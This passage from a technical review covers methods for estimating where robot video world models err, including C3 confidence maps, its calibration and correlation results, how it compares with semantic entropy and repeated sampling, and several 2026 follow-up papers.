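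A map of confidences in latent space is hard to read, and the video decoder can't display it because it is built to decode encoded pictures. C3 therefore encodes solid red, green and blue frames, blends their latents according to the confidence in each region, and decodes the result into a colored map over the pixels.

### What C3 found

The main experiments used Bridge, a collection of videos of a robot arm in toy kitchens and similar settings, and DROID, which covers a different arm and more varied scenes. The expected calibration error was 7.3% on DROID and 10.0% on 50 new trajectories that the researchers recorded with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects or gripper attachments. In some examples, the model generated a carrot or a green object in the gripper that wasn't there, and the map marked it as doubtful.

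C3's ranking results were weaker than its calibration results, which shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for the fixed-threshold version and −0.17 for the flexible version. On DROID, it was −0.15. The examples suggest that C3 finds some striking errors, but the correlations show that its confidence is only a rough guide to where errors are.

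One experiment compared C3 with repeated sampling, which generates several videos from the same input and uses their variance as the uncertainty score. This variance had a correlation of 0.42 with error, compared with −0.36 for C3. (The signs differ because C3 measures confidence.) Repeated sampling was therefore slightly better, but C3 needed only one video. The raw noise in the diffusion process had a correlation of −0.01 with error, so it was useless as a score.

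The theoretical guarantee of calibration applies only to data like the training data and assumes that training finds the best possible predictor. The researchers also warn that C3 may lose track of a doubtful region in long videos, because the model sees only a limited number of earlier frames. Calibration also depended on the generation procedure. With diffusion forcing, which lets frames have different noise levels, the calibration error rose to about 33%.

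### A map answers a different question

C3's map describes one video, whereas semantic entropy describes the distribution of outputs for a prompt. If a generator wrongly adds the same carrot to every sample, the entropy may be zero, but the map can mark the carrot if similar errors occurred in training. If a generator produces videos of a die roll whose outcomes vary as they should, the entropy should be high. A map trained on recordings would mark the top face as doubtful in every clip, even though each clip shows a valid roll.

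Averaging the map doesn't give an entropy. If the confidence is 0.1 in the 5% of the picture around the gripper and 0.95 elsewhere, the average is 0.91, even though the only part that matters is probably wrong. The map also doesn't show which regions would be wrong together, and the entropy depends on this. Five regions with a confidence of 0.5 could all depend on whether the gripper holds the pot, or on five independent events. If each event has two equally likely outcomes, the entropy is 0.69 nats in the first case and 3.47 in the second.

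The table compares what the methods need for each new prompt or action sequence, once any training is complete.

| Method | Outputs | Information from the generator | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 10 answers | Only the answers | Spread of meanings |
| Bayesian version | About 6 answers | Token probabilities | Spread of meanings |
| Semantic entropy probe | One answer or none | Hidden states | Whether the spread is high |
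| S-QUBED | 100 videos | Only the videos | Spread of embeddings |
| C3 | 1 video | Internal features | Errors in each region |

### Successors in 2026

*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapted C3 to an older network design and tested it on a different set of robot tasks. Its confidence predictor has 8.2 million parameters, compared with 2.33 billion for the video model. The predictor's scores separated the 5% of regions with the largest errors from the rest with an AUROC of 76.1%. But of the 5% of regions it rated riskiest, only a little under a quarter were among those with the largest errors. Liu, Wu and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful for ranking but don't mark the exact boundaries of errors.

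They used the scores to decide which tasks needed more training data. With 40% of the available data, this gave better results than the other selection methods on seven of nine measures. They also tried giving risky regions more weight in training, whereas Liu, Wang and colleagues gave them less weight when training their fast student. Extra weight makes sense if the model can still learn the region, and less weight if the target itself is unreliable, but a single uncertainty score doesn't show which is the case.

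Other methods avoid error labels. *MEND* (2026) computes confidence by comparing the predicted latent with a bell-shaped reference distribution. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) uses signals from the encoder, the decoder and the part that predicts the next state. When these signals guided data collection, a 350-million-parameter model could adapt to a new environment from as few as 50 recorded trajectories.

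*Decoupled Drift-Diffusion World Models for Consistent Future Frame Prediction* (Arapin, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses an uncertainty map during generation. One network predicts the next frame and a variance for each region. A diffusion model then samples the uncertain regions, such as areas that were hidden until the camera moved, while the rest stays close to the prediction. The paper calls the map aleatoric, but a network trained this way will also predict a high variance where it has learned too little.

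Denoising can also provide a score for a finished video. *Proprio* (2026) adds noise to a video and measures how well the generator predicts how to remove it. When a real video was paired with a physically flawed one from the same generator, the real video scored better 82.2% of the time. This is promising, but real and generated videos differ in more than their physics, so a test with only generated videos would be more informative. *Where Compute Matters* (2026) predicts an uncertainty map during denoising, but uses it to decide where the network should do more computation, not to find factual errors.

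Internal scores like these have a limit similar to the one that self-consistent errors expose in text. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) distinguishes videos that have low likelihood under the generator from those that have high likelihood but break physical laws. The generator's likelihood can help with the first group, but the second requires outside knowledge of physics, which the paper's sampling method adds.

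Even an accurate error map may not be enough for a robot to choose the right action. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the more convincing of two predicted videos leads to the wrong action. A background error may not affect the choice, while a small error in the gripper's position can change which action looks best. The paper therefore tests whether a model can be trusted for a particular planning decision, using the model's error and how well its training data cover the actions being considered. In simulated and real robot tasks, this test separated good decisions from bad ones, while video quality did not.
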